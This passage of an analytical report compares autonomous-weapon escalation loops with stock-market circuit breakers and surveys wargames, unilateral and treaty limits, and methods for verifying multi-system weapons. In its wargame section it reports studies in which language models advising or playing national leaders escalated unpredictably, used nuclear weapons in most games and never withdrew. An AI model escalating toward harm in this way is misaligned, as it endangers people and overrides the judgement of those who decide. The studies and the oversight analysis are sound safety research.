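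The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) looked at the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, which widens when traders are unsure of a price. Of three funds that tracked the S&P 500, two had gaps about six times their usual size. The third was halted twice, and between the halts its gap reached more than 250 times the average. Halting a fund also stopped trading in its options, which then went longer without firm prices even when trading was allowed. The halts may have made things worse, or they may have hit the funds that were already in the most trouble. The analysis, done by consultants, was exploratory and did not try to separate these two explanations.

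Another breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, but it never triggered. The SEC's staff explained why in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8 per cent, while the published index fell only 5.2 per cent because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. The only safeguard that could have stopped everyone together therefore relied on outdated prices. An operator who approves an attack from a video three minutes out of date has the same problem.

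Restarting trading after a pause also caused trouble. NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* explains that if a share's main exchange could not reopen it within ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading the share. In January 2017 the SEC approved a change that makes the pause last until the main exchange has reopened the share (Federal Register, 2017). The exchanges also agreed that nobody may resume trading in a share that has no price band.

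### A halt that sellers raced to beat

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the index reached 5 per cent at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and lasted about six minutes before the market shut for the day at 1:33. On 7 January the market shut within half an hour of opening. The regulator withdrew the breaker that night.

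In China, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do so before the index fell another two percentage points and triggered the second. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* (2016) thought the Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together. Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* reports that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

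Economists call this rush the *magnet effect*. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show with a mathematical model that prices become more volatile as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Their trading data fit the model. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests, based on another model, that the effect weakens if halts are triggered by how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen.

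The American breaker finally triggered in March 2020, on four days when news of the pandemic was driving prices down. On 16 March it stopped the market one second after the opening. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed trading without causing harm. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Neither study is impartial, because exchanges and trading firms wrote the first and the exchanges' trade body wrote the second. The halts did not stop the market from falling, and it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. But it did not reach the second threshold on any of the four days, and nothing like the Chinese race to sell followed.

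Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Everyone in the American market received the same halt message, had a legal duty to obey it, and had rehearsed the restart. The organisations that distribute the market's prices test the breaker four times a year. The futures exchange later changed its rules so that it reopens five minutes before the shares do after a halt, which gives traders a price to start from.

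| What a halt needs | How American exchanges provide it | What two enemies have |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that everyone accepts | A published index | Each side's own sensors, which the other side tries to fool |
| Authority over every party | Law and exchange rules | Nobody who can order both sides to stop |
| A safe way to restart | An auction that firms have practised | No procedure, and an advantage for whoever resumes first |

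Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, and CME Group asked for clearer rules on when to do so. Armies have no equivalent remedy, because they can't undo an attack after the weapon has hit.

### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre took the comparison between markets and battlefields furthest in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He warned of a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict before people can control it. The argument has roughly four premises:

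1. Speed wins battles, so competition pushes militaries to let machines act without waiting for people.
2. Rival machines will affect each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand.
3. Their actions can follow one another faster than people can step in.
4. Battlefields have no circuit breaker.

It would follow that an accident could grow into serious fighting that no leader had chosen.

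The fourth premise is true, and the second is hard to deny, since neither side will let the other test its weapons. The first is more open to doubt. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, accept it and expect people to move from making decisions to supervising them, and finally to holding a kill switch, unless a treaty prevents it. They compare the process to a fist fight, in which anyone who stops to think gets hit. Their forecast rests on this analogy, and their own account of Aegis, the combat system on Vincennes, partly counts against it. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior sailors decides which automatic behaviours the captain will be able to switch on. Commanders have good reason to limit automatic behaviour in this way, because they can't plan with a force they can't predict.

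Scharre himself said in an undated Harvard International Review interview, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that fully autonomous weapons were not a major part of American or Chinese planning, and that he saw no public sign of either country developing them. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine, which anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, suggests that competitive pressure to automate has grown since. A commander who would prefer to keep tight control of her weapons may still loosen it because she expects the enemy to do the same and fears losing.

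Physical limits count against the third premise. Trading programs can respond to each other thousands of times a second, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres. If each side waited for the other's missile to land before answering, ten responses would take most of an hour. Ammunition is also limited, and a loop that starts with two drones and grows fourteenfold needs 28 drones.

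This objection holds for weapons that are far apart but is much weaker at close range. A drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses one kilometre in 20 seconds. Jamming and cyber-attacks take almost no time to arrive. A system may also respond to a launch, or to a radar locking on, long before anything hits it. The F-16 pilot who fired at the Patriot radar in 2003 was responding to a radar signal.

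Political leaders also have a chance to intervene, because two groups of drones can destroy each other without starting a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off shortly before they were due. No American had died, and he had hours to decide. If 200 sailors had been killed and a second attack had seemed to be on its way, he might have had less time and been under more pressure to strike.

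The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is most worried about decisions of that kind. Its article describes a scenario in which an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania. Commanders have only a few minutes, too little time to verify the warning, so they accept the system's proposed response. The article argues that human involvement might then only delay the escalation. One side's software can cause this by giving the people who approve the response a wrong account of events, even without a rapid exchange between rival machines.

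The remaining danger is narrower than a war fought entirely by machines. Automatic systems at close range could plausibly do great damage in a minute or two. Leaders would then have to decide what to do next, with people already dead and each side's software indicating that the other was at fault.

### What the wargames add

No war has yet provided a clear case of such a loop, so researchers have turned to games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the countries' forces had many autonomous systems. Human players decided how much freedom to give the machines. At one point, systems set to act autonomously responded to an unexpected event with force that the people in charge would not have wanted. Players also gave their systems more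 autonomy to show resolve.

This last finding counts against the hope that fear of losing control will keep commanders cautious. In a crisis, giving up some control can be a useful threat, because the opponent sees that you may be unable to stop. But this was a single game with imagined technology. It shows that informed people can get into this trouble, but it is almost no evidence of how often they would.

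Later researchers replaced the human players with language models, which made it easier to run many games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes without provocation, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

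In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, asked seven newer models for advice on 400 written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. But each scenario was a separate question with no opponent responding, so the study measured the models' initial tendencies in a crisis and could not show whether they would keep escalating in response to each other.

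In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than a retreat, and no model ever gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This resembles the rush to sell before China's second threshold and suggests that the rules of the game produced some of the escalation.

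That 95 per cent should not be treated as a forecast, because Payne's models chose from a ladder of moves that included nuclear use, in a fictional world where nobody could die, and no human players faced the same crises for comparison. Each turn in these games also represents a long deliberation by a national leader, while a loop between a gun and a drone would take seconds. The language-model games are therefore mostly relevant to the Suwałki kind of danger, in which a leader takes a machine's advice.

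None of these studies tested a halt. Researchers could test one cheaply by running the same simulated crises with and without a compulsory pause, which would also show whether players rush to act before the pause begins. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants the Pentagon's AI office to run simulations of this sort.

### What one side can do alone

One side can slow a loop on its own, whereas a halt requires authority over everyone. If the enemy answers every action with 1.3 times its strength, the loop shrinks as long as our side answers with less than 77 per cent of the strength of each enemy action, since 1.3 × 0.77 is about 1. The cheaper bookseller undercut its rival by a fraction of 1 per cent, but such mild restraint isn't enough, and it would have had to charge less than 79 per cent of the rival's price to stop the rise.

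**A pause before retaliation** slows an exchange rather than limiting its strength. Suppose our side waits 60 seconds before each response while the enemy still takes two seconds. Ten alternating responses then take just over five minutes instead of 20 seconds, and a person might understand what is happening before it gets much worse. The pause should apply to attacks on whoever fired, but not to defence against incoming weapons. A ship could shoot down a missile at once and still wait a minute before its software attacked the launcher. During that minute, the launcher may fire again or drive away.

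**A rate limit** caps how many attacks a force may make automatically in a given period, after which each further attack needs a person's approval. If the cap keeps the force's responses to twice the strength of the first action, an enemy that answers with 1.3 times what it receives will not exceed 2.6 times the strength of that action. This bound does not hold for an enemy that has decided to attack regardless of how the force responds. Such an enemy could also use up the limit with cheap decoys before launching its real attack, so the limit suits weapons that strike at the enemy better than those that protect a crew.

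**An exclusion zone** keeps automatic weapons away from places where they might meet the other side's. Drones kept 20 kilometres from a border need nearly seven minutes to reach it at 50 metres a second. The side that holds them back also loses whatever they could have seen or hit within those 20 kilometres.

The market cases suggest how to design these limits. In 2015, separate halts left traders unable to price the funds that were still trading. Similarly, if three neighbouring brigades each have their own rate limit, one may stop firing while the others are relying on it for cover. Headquarters would need to know which limits had been reached and who was providing cover instead. If firing stops completely at a known threshold, the enemy, and perhaps one's own commanders, have a reason to act just before it is reached. Tightening the limit gradually reduces that incentive.

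One-sided restraint also has a military weakness. An enemy who learns of the 60-second pause can act freely for that long, and the danger depends on how much it can destroy in that time. The risk is probably worth taking for two navies patrolling the same strait in peacetime, but probably not for an army whose only bridge is under attack.

### What rivals would have to agree on

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties that would require every military AI system, on both sides of a conflict, to contain a circuit breaker. The circuit breakers would use a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too quickly, all autonomous weapons and decision aids would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued.

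The proposal meets none of the requirements for a halt. Two enemies would have to accept one measure of the fighting when each has reason to distort it, and even the S&P 500 was wrong on the morning it was needed, though nobody was attacking it. Each side would control its own breaker and could switch it off. The article cites the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but that body's inspectors can take samples at a factory, whereas an army could change its software an hour after an inspector left. The sides also couldn't guarantee over an unreliable link that they would stop together, as the two generals problem shows. A pause also favours whichever side has just seized something. The article acknowledges that aggressors might exploit the breaker but replies that a local defeat is better than a wider war, an argument that the side being invaded is unlikely to accept.

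A more modest agreement could cover only behaviour that anyone nearby can observe, so neither side would have to open its software to inspection. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years in which their ships had harassed and sometimes hit each other. It forbade crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, set out signals for declaring intentions, and required the two navies to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Scharre suggests it as one model for autonomous systems in contested areas. An equivalent might require uncrewed vessels to stay a fixed distance from the other side's ships and avoid pointing targeting radars at them.

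*Hotlines* connect leaders or commanders directly, as one has between Washington and Moscow since 1963. A call takes minutes at best, so it can't interrupt an exchange that lasts 20 seconds. It may help a great deal afterward, when one government needs to tell another that the launch was a malfunction. To be believed, that government would have to show that it had already stopped its own machines, so a hotline works best alongside the one-sided limits.

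*Markings* could show the other side that a vehicle has nobody on board, or that it will respond automatically if anyone comes too close. A captain who knows this may keep his distance, or at least not mistake a drone's turn for a threat from a person. But marking a vehicle as empty could make it a more tempting target, and in wartime either side could use false markings.

Scharre judges any such agreement by whether states keep to it. He thought a public statement that people will always decide on nuclear launches would be an easy start, and complained that neither China nor Russia had made one. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment doesn't cover drones, ships and air-defence guns, the machines most likely to meet by accident. Agreements about those would help mostly in peacetime and in crises, while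 both governments still want to avoid a fight. Once they are at war, each side has to rely mostly on the limits it has put on its own weapons to protect it against a loop.

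## Can the requirement be shown to hold before the systems meet?

A force that limits its own weapons still needs evidence that the limits will work when other machines are nearby. Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no number. A force might, for example, want to be 95 per cent confident that its drones will attack something the operator didn't approve in fewer than one engagement in 10,000.

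If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester needs enough trials that a drone with an unacceptable rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The tester would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take just over eight years at ten live trials a day. If one trial failed, the total would rise to about 47,000. Even a drone ten times better than required, failing on average once in 100,000 engagements, would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

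The trials must also be representative, which means that each condition comes up about as often as it would in real engagements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, threats and teammates could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. A random sample of 30,000 trials from real use would be enough however many combinations exist, but testers can't draw that sample from a future war. Trials that don't include a friendly jammer, for example, provide no evidence about how the systems would behave when one is present.

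Each additional type of system adds more combinations to test. Forty types of weapon, sensor and software make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Testing every pair 30,000 times would take 23.4 million trials, not counting meetings between two systems of the same type. A forty-first type would add 40 pairs and 780 groups of three. Testers can skip many combinations because most of these systems will never meet or can't affect each other, but they first have to work out which ones to skip. Missouri's decoys and Jarrett's gun exchanged no messages, so a tester might easily have skipped that pair.

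*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, concludes that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, partly because their subsystems interact unpredictably. It cites one article for this, which models the reliability of a military drone under attack. The arithmetic above is a stronger reason to doubt that trials alone can show whether the requirement holds.

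Engineers therefore combine trials with other methods. The next four parts use a small example in which a camera drone follows a vehicle, an operator approves an attack on it, and an armed drone carries out the attack. The armed drone must attack only that vehicle, and only while the approval is valid.

### Looking for unsafe commands

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is a procedure for finding hazards, based on Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe, and finally they work out what could cause that. The third step might produce this table for the example:

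| How a command can be unsafe | Approval | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A launcher escapes | The drone attacks although a child has appeared |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The vehicle is a milk tanker | The drone turns away from a launcher that is about to fire |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vehicle has moved since the picture | The drone can no longer turn away |
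| It lasts too long or stops too soon | It is still valid when the farmer's van arrives | The drone resumes the attack a minute later |

In the last step, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts look for reasons a controller might issue an unsafe command and reasons a command might not arrive or take effect. Better operator training could help prevent unsafe commands, but it would not stop a jammer from blocking a cancellation.

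*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to a very similar case, in which an operator approves or rejects plans that software makes for several drones. The analysis produced 130 scenarios that could lead to harm, 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. In one scenario, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking a version before the next one replaces it. In another, a plan goes out of date between approval and execution, and nothing in the system is designed to detect the change. The paper treats approval as a momentary command, so it doesn't consider whether an approval might last too long. That question does apply to an approval with an expiry time, because it has a duration.

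That study analysed an abstract model, so it can't show which of the 130 scenarios would happen in practice. The Department of Defense describes a more practical test, a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas. A team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety reviews but before it flew. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the software and a person, and the findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that STPA can find hazards that ordinary reviews miss, but it doesn't show how many remained. The department also warns that the quality of STPA's results varies widely with the analysts' expertise, and that the method doesn't directly produce probabilities.

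Two commands may also be dangerous only in combination. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extended STPA to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Suppose a second operator takes over the armed drone at the end of a shift. For a moment, neither operator may be watching the truck, or both may approve an attack on it. The first may send a cancellation just after the drone has stopped accepting her commands, or each may believe only the other can cancel.

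If three controllers can each give or withhold five commands, there are 32,768 possible combinations. Kopeikin's algorithm handles this many combinations by analysing the commands at a more abstract level. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Some of that improvement may have come from analysing the system a second time.

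A Norwegian study, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar extension to real operators. The researchers observed a five-day certification course in which operators managed up to three drones and switched between two roles. The operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion. Alerts about new detections sometimes overwhelmed them, and they were unsure whether a drone would continue a task they had given it. Observers had noticed coordination problems before the analysis began, so the study shows that the method can organise known problems and suggest remedies, but not that it would have predicted them.

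### Writing down what each system relies on

A *contract*, in this engineering sense, states what a system assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption is true. Contracts for the example might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | It has a clear view | It reports a merged track within 2 seconds |
| Radio link | Nobody is jamming it | It delivers each message within 1 second |
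| Armed drone | The report arrives at least 4 seconds before impact | It turns away |
| Operator | The picture is less than 10 seconds old, and she has 20 seconds to review it | She catches nine wrong targets in ten |

The engineers then check that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of the others. Here the delays add up to seven seconds. If the truck's track merges with the van's more than seven seconds before impact, the drone will turn away, provided that the view is clear and the radio works, but if they merge later, it may not. The engineers have found this seven-second gap before anyone has built the drones, and they can decide whether to shorten it. They can also see that jamming removes the guarantee unless the armed drone turns away whenever regular reports stop.

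The operator's line is less secure than the others because it describes her average catch rate, which can change when she is tired or the requests she reviews get harder. An engineer can measure that rate but can't guarantee it by design.

Forty systems need only 40 contracts, and software can compare them much faster than testers can fly 780 pairs. But the comparison covers only what is written in the contracts. Contracts could have protected Missouri only if one had described how Jarrett's gun would respond to a neighbour's decoys. Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the camera drone's contract requires it to hold its position if the armed drone keeps clear, and the armed drone's contract requires it to keep clear if the camera drone holds its position. If both drones move at once, neither has broken its contract.

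There is little published evidence on how well contracts work for groups of weapons. *CPS Engineering* (2021) describes a plan to combine contracts with STPA for small drones, and later for coordinated fleets, but the work was still in progress.

### Checking every state

In *model checking*, engineers describe a system as a finite set of states, and a program follows every possible step from one state to another. If any sequence of steps reaches a forbidden state, the program prints that sequence.

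A very simple model of the example could have four parts:

- The operator has not approved, has approved or has cancelled.
- The message on its way to the armed drone is an approval, a cancellation or nothing.
- The track follows the approved vehicle or another one.
- The armed drone is waiting, holding an approval or attacking.

These make 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. The program would soon find a failure in which the operator approves, the approval arrives, she cancels, and the drone attacks before the cancellation reaches it. The two generals problem shows that no exchange of messages can rule this out. But if the engineers add a clock and the 60-second expiry rule to the model, they can prove that no attack breaks that rule.

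Such a proof covers sequences of events that no tester would think to try. But the number of states grows quickly as systems are added. If each armed drone has its own state and its own incoming message, three drones make 4,374 combinations and ten make about 21 billion. Treating identical drones as interchangeable reduces the 21 billion to about 260,000, but this doesn't work for a neighbouring brigade's gun or jammer.

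The proof also applies only as far as the model matches reality. This model leaves out the operator's reasons for approving, so the program can't detect that she mistook a milk tanker for a launcher. The Department of Defense says that formal methods may not suit complex interactions with the physical world, which is where many of the failures described earlier began. According to *CPS Engineering*, engineers can already verify, for example, that a small drone reaches its set speed and altitude despite disturbances. Verifying one aircraft's flight control is much easier than showing that an approval binds a group.

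### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can include details that a 54-state model leaves out, such as the camera angle, the van's speed and the delay of each message. It is also fast. If each engagement lasts ten minutes and the simulation runs 100 times faster than real time, one computer can finish 30,000 engagements in 50 hours.

Random runs are an inefficient way to look for rare failures. If a failure occurs in one run in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A guided search is quicker. After each run, the program measures how close the armed drone came to hitting the wrong vehicle, then chooses new conditions similar to those that produced the nearest misses. But these runs don't represent normal use, so a tester can't calculate a failure rate from them. Finding 50 failures in a guided search of 1,000 runs doesn't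 mean that the drone fails 5 per cent of the time, and finding none doesn't show that it is safe.

Simulation can expose problems, as the coastal-defence simulation by Borghoff and colleagues did with the duplicate interception described earlier. But Johnson and colleagues object that a simulation reveals only what someone has set it up to test, and that simulations often include few adverse conditions and automation that never fails. In the Norwegian course, Stensrud and colleagues found that the simulator lacked genuine time pressure, social and emotional stress, and realistic bad conditions, which limited how far coordination skills learned in it carried over to live flights.

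The Department of Defense recommends alternating between simulations and tests with real equipment. Testers run very large numbers of cheap simulations, then repeat the most informative conditions with real equipment. If the results differ, the simulation is probably wrong, so they correct it and run it again. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, adds that good test scores for a component or a whole system may not correspond directly to good performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). A camera that recognises 99 per cent of trucks in a test set could still be a poor basis for approvals if the enemy parks its launchers among milk tankers.

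### Updates, learned software and enemies

Software changes after the tests. If each of the 40 types gets two updates a year, and each update could affect how that type interacts with the other 39, testers have to make 3,120 pairwise checks a year, more than eight a day. The Department of Defense suggests isolating critical software so that most updates to the rest need little retesting. That works when engineers can tell which software is critical. A new rule for merging tracks might look like a minor improvement to a map, but in the truck example it could change which vehicle an approval covers.

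The department also expects to keep testing a system after fielding it, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. This is probably unavoidable, but it means the first real meeting between two systems may be part of the testing.

Learned components cause a different problem because they have no full specification for a proof to check. Engineers can write down exactly when an approval expires, but they can't write a complete rule for which patterns of pixels are a rocket launcher, so they train a program on examples. They can describe the conditions the program is meant for, but Larwood and colleagues call validating such a description an open research question. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many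 AI components. Programs that continue learning in use can also lose the ability to handle important situations because they rarely encounter them.

The Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about complex software if a validated runtime monitor could block the software's dangerous actions. This is reasonable for time limits and boundaries, but not for recognising the target.

An enemy's system can't be tested before it appears. Testers can use stand-ins, but the department notes that these may rest on wrong assumptions about how an enemy behaves. As with interlocks, a failure rate measured in trials means little once an enemy is looking for the conditions that cause failures.

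The best response is probably to prove claims that hold whatever the enemy does. In a formal model, engineers can let an enemy delay, delete or copy any message, and check that the armed drone still never starts an attack without a valid, unexpired approval. The proof would still rely on the enemy not having stolen the signing key or tampered with the drone. No similar proof can show that the drone will hit the right vehicle when the enemy feeds it false positions or shows it decoys.

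### Combining the evidence

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one large claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and lists the facts that would undermine them. For the example, the large claim is that the armed drone attacks only what the operator approved:

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
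| The analysts found the important hazards | STPA, including neighbouring units | A near miss that nobody had listed, or a new type of system in the area |
| Each part keeps its contract | Tests of that part | An update or retraining |
| The contracts together bind the group | Model checking | A change to a message, a time limit or a fallback response |
| The simulation resembles reality | Live trials of selected conditions | A live result that the simulation didn't predict |
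| The operator catches enough wrong requests | Seeded test cases during normal shifts | More requests, fewer staff or a new screen |
| The drone operates only in conditions that the tests covered | Mission plans and records | A new region or a new enemy tactic |

The right-hand column is useful only if someone is assigned to watch for these changes and has the power to withdraw the drone. It also depends on the neighbouring brigade reporting its own updates, though there may be no rule requiring it to.

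A safety case can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an unapproved attack can happen only if the targeting software and the monitor both fail, and each must fail less than once in 100 engagements. About 300 failure-free trials of each would support those rates, and multiplying them gives a combined rate of 1 in 10,000. These 600 trials could replace the 30,000 needed to show this directly, but only if the two fail independently. Testing each part alone can't reveal shared causes of failure. If such causes account for 5 per cent of each part's failures, the beta-factor formula given earlier puts the combined rate at about 1 in 1,700.

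Combining claims can also make the conclusion weaker than it looks. If the engineers are 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 74 per cent sure that all six are true. The Department of Defense acknowledges that judging overall confidence in a safety case is difficult, especially when parts of it rest on opinion. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so someone else should be paid to look for its weakest claim.

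### What official testers have reported

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before they are mass-produced. Its *Strategy Implementation Plan* for fiscal year 2024 considered how to measure *kill webs*, networks that link many sensors to many weapons. It said testers should establish an accurate representation of the battlefield and efficient ways to evaluate "system-of-systems performance." DOT&E had also worked with developers of autonomous vessels on test methods, and it said that digital models need live data to stay realistic.

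According to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), DOT&E's annual report found that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI. The office hoped that new manuals would help, and its *Executive Summary* lists one on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. More recently, DOT&E's *T&E Resources* describes support for a test network that connects friendly sensors to weapons, using any mixture of live, recorded and simulated parts. Testers would need this kind of equipment to find out whether an approval still holds when systems meet, but building it is only a first step.

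The Department of Defense writes in its 2025 guidebook that testing integrated systems is necessary but can't detect every emergent behaviour, and it doesn't claim that its recommended methods are enough to guarantee success. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the department's wider testing policies not fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The office made 13 recommendations.

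Independent scrutiny has meanwhile declined. According to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, DOT&E lost more than half its staff and cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. It later removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon described this as a security measure, although the reports stayed online for at least two weeks afterwards.

The public documents describe methods, needs and test equipment, but no test office appears to have published how many multi-system trials of autonomous weapons it has run, or how often an approval or cancellation failed to control the whole group. Classified results may exist, and there are good reasons not to tell an enemy which combinations fail. But nobody outside the department can check whether its confidence is sufficient without seeing those results.

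## Should a person have to approve every engagement?

Nobody has shown publicly that one person's approval can control a whole group of interacting machines, so it is an open question whether armies should rely on such approvals. In the truck example, some people would want the operator to approve the attack on that particular truck. Others would let a commander approve attacks on any rocket launcher in the valley for the next half hour. Some would let the drones choose their targets while the operator watches how the group behaves, and some would forbid certain weapons regardless of who supervises them. Many governments and campaigners combine these positions.

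### A decision for each target

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies software for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, the company fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that people should make the final decision to use force, because AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. More reliable software could remove that objection. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch says in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that machines should never decide who lives and dies, an objection that would apply however reliable the software became. Her principle leaves open how specific the human decision has to be, since a commander who approves a half-hour hunt for launchers has also decided something about who may die.

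International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, gives a more specific reason to have a person approve each attack. It requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Either can change when a van stops beside a truck, and a person who looks at the scene seconds before the attack can take that into account. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the American broadcaster NPR that machines struggle to understand context and are very likely to misidentify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

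When several machines interact, an operator giving this kind of approval is more likely to catch problems that arise before she presses the button than those that arise afterwards. She might notice a wrong label or a child near the truck. But she probably won't notice that the system has since switched to tracking a farmer's van, or that three drones are attacking on the basis of one approval. Requiring her approval does slow an escalation loop on her own side, because each further attack has to wait for her.

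Approving every engagement also takes time and staff, which a crew with a missile ten seconds away can't spare. According to Bloomberg's report, some targeting experts hope more automation will help reviewers, for example by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd. This would give the operator a second source of evidence, provided the targeting data didn't come from the same map.

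### A decision for an area and a time

Diplomats in Geneva have worked mainly on rules of this kind under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. They meet in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, states that countries should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake on its own. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it does not expressly require a person to approve each target.

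Armies already attack this way. An artillery commander may approve fire on a wood where enemy troops are hiding, even if she can't see each soldier. As with Devitt's advance directives, she has time to get legal advice, and the limits still apply if a jammer cuts communications.

Choosing the right area can protect people as well as a reviewer does. Suppose the drones' software mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a rocket launcher, and its errors are independent:

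| Civilian trucks in the area | Who checks the software's choice | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nobody | 39% |
| 100 | An operator who catches nine errors in ten | 5% |
| 10 | Nobody | 5% |

In this example, choosing an area with a tenth of the traffic reduces the risk as much as adding the operator. But this approach works only if the commander knows how much traffic to expect. If refugees start using the valley road ten minutes after she signs, the risk rises with no one watching the road.

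The limits also have to cover the right group of machines. The GGE on LAWS defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under that definition, the three armed drones, the fusion program and probably the surveillance drone form one system, so a limit of one engagement would apply to all of them together, which is better than a separate limit for each drone. But if two brigades' drones happen to search the same valley, they don't form an integrated combination. If each brigade's system may make three attacks, the two systems could make six without either exceeding its limit.

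Another clause in the draft prohibits a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. This would not have saved the farmer in the van, because the approved area, time and type of target all stayed the same when the fusion program attached the truck's track number to his van.

### Supervising the group's behaviour

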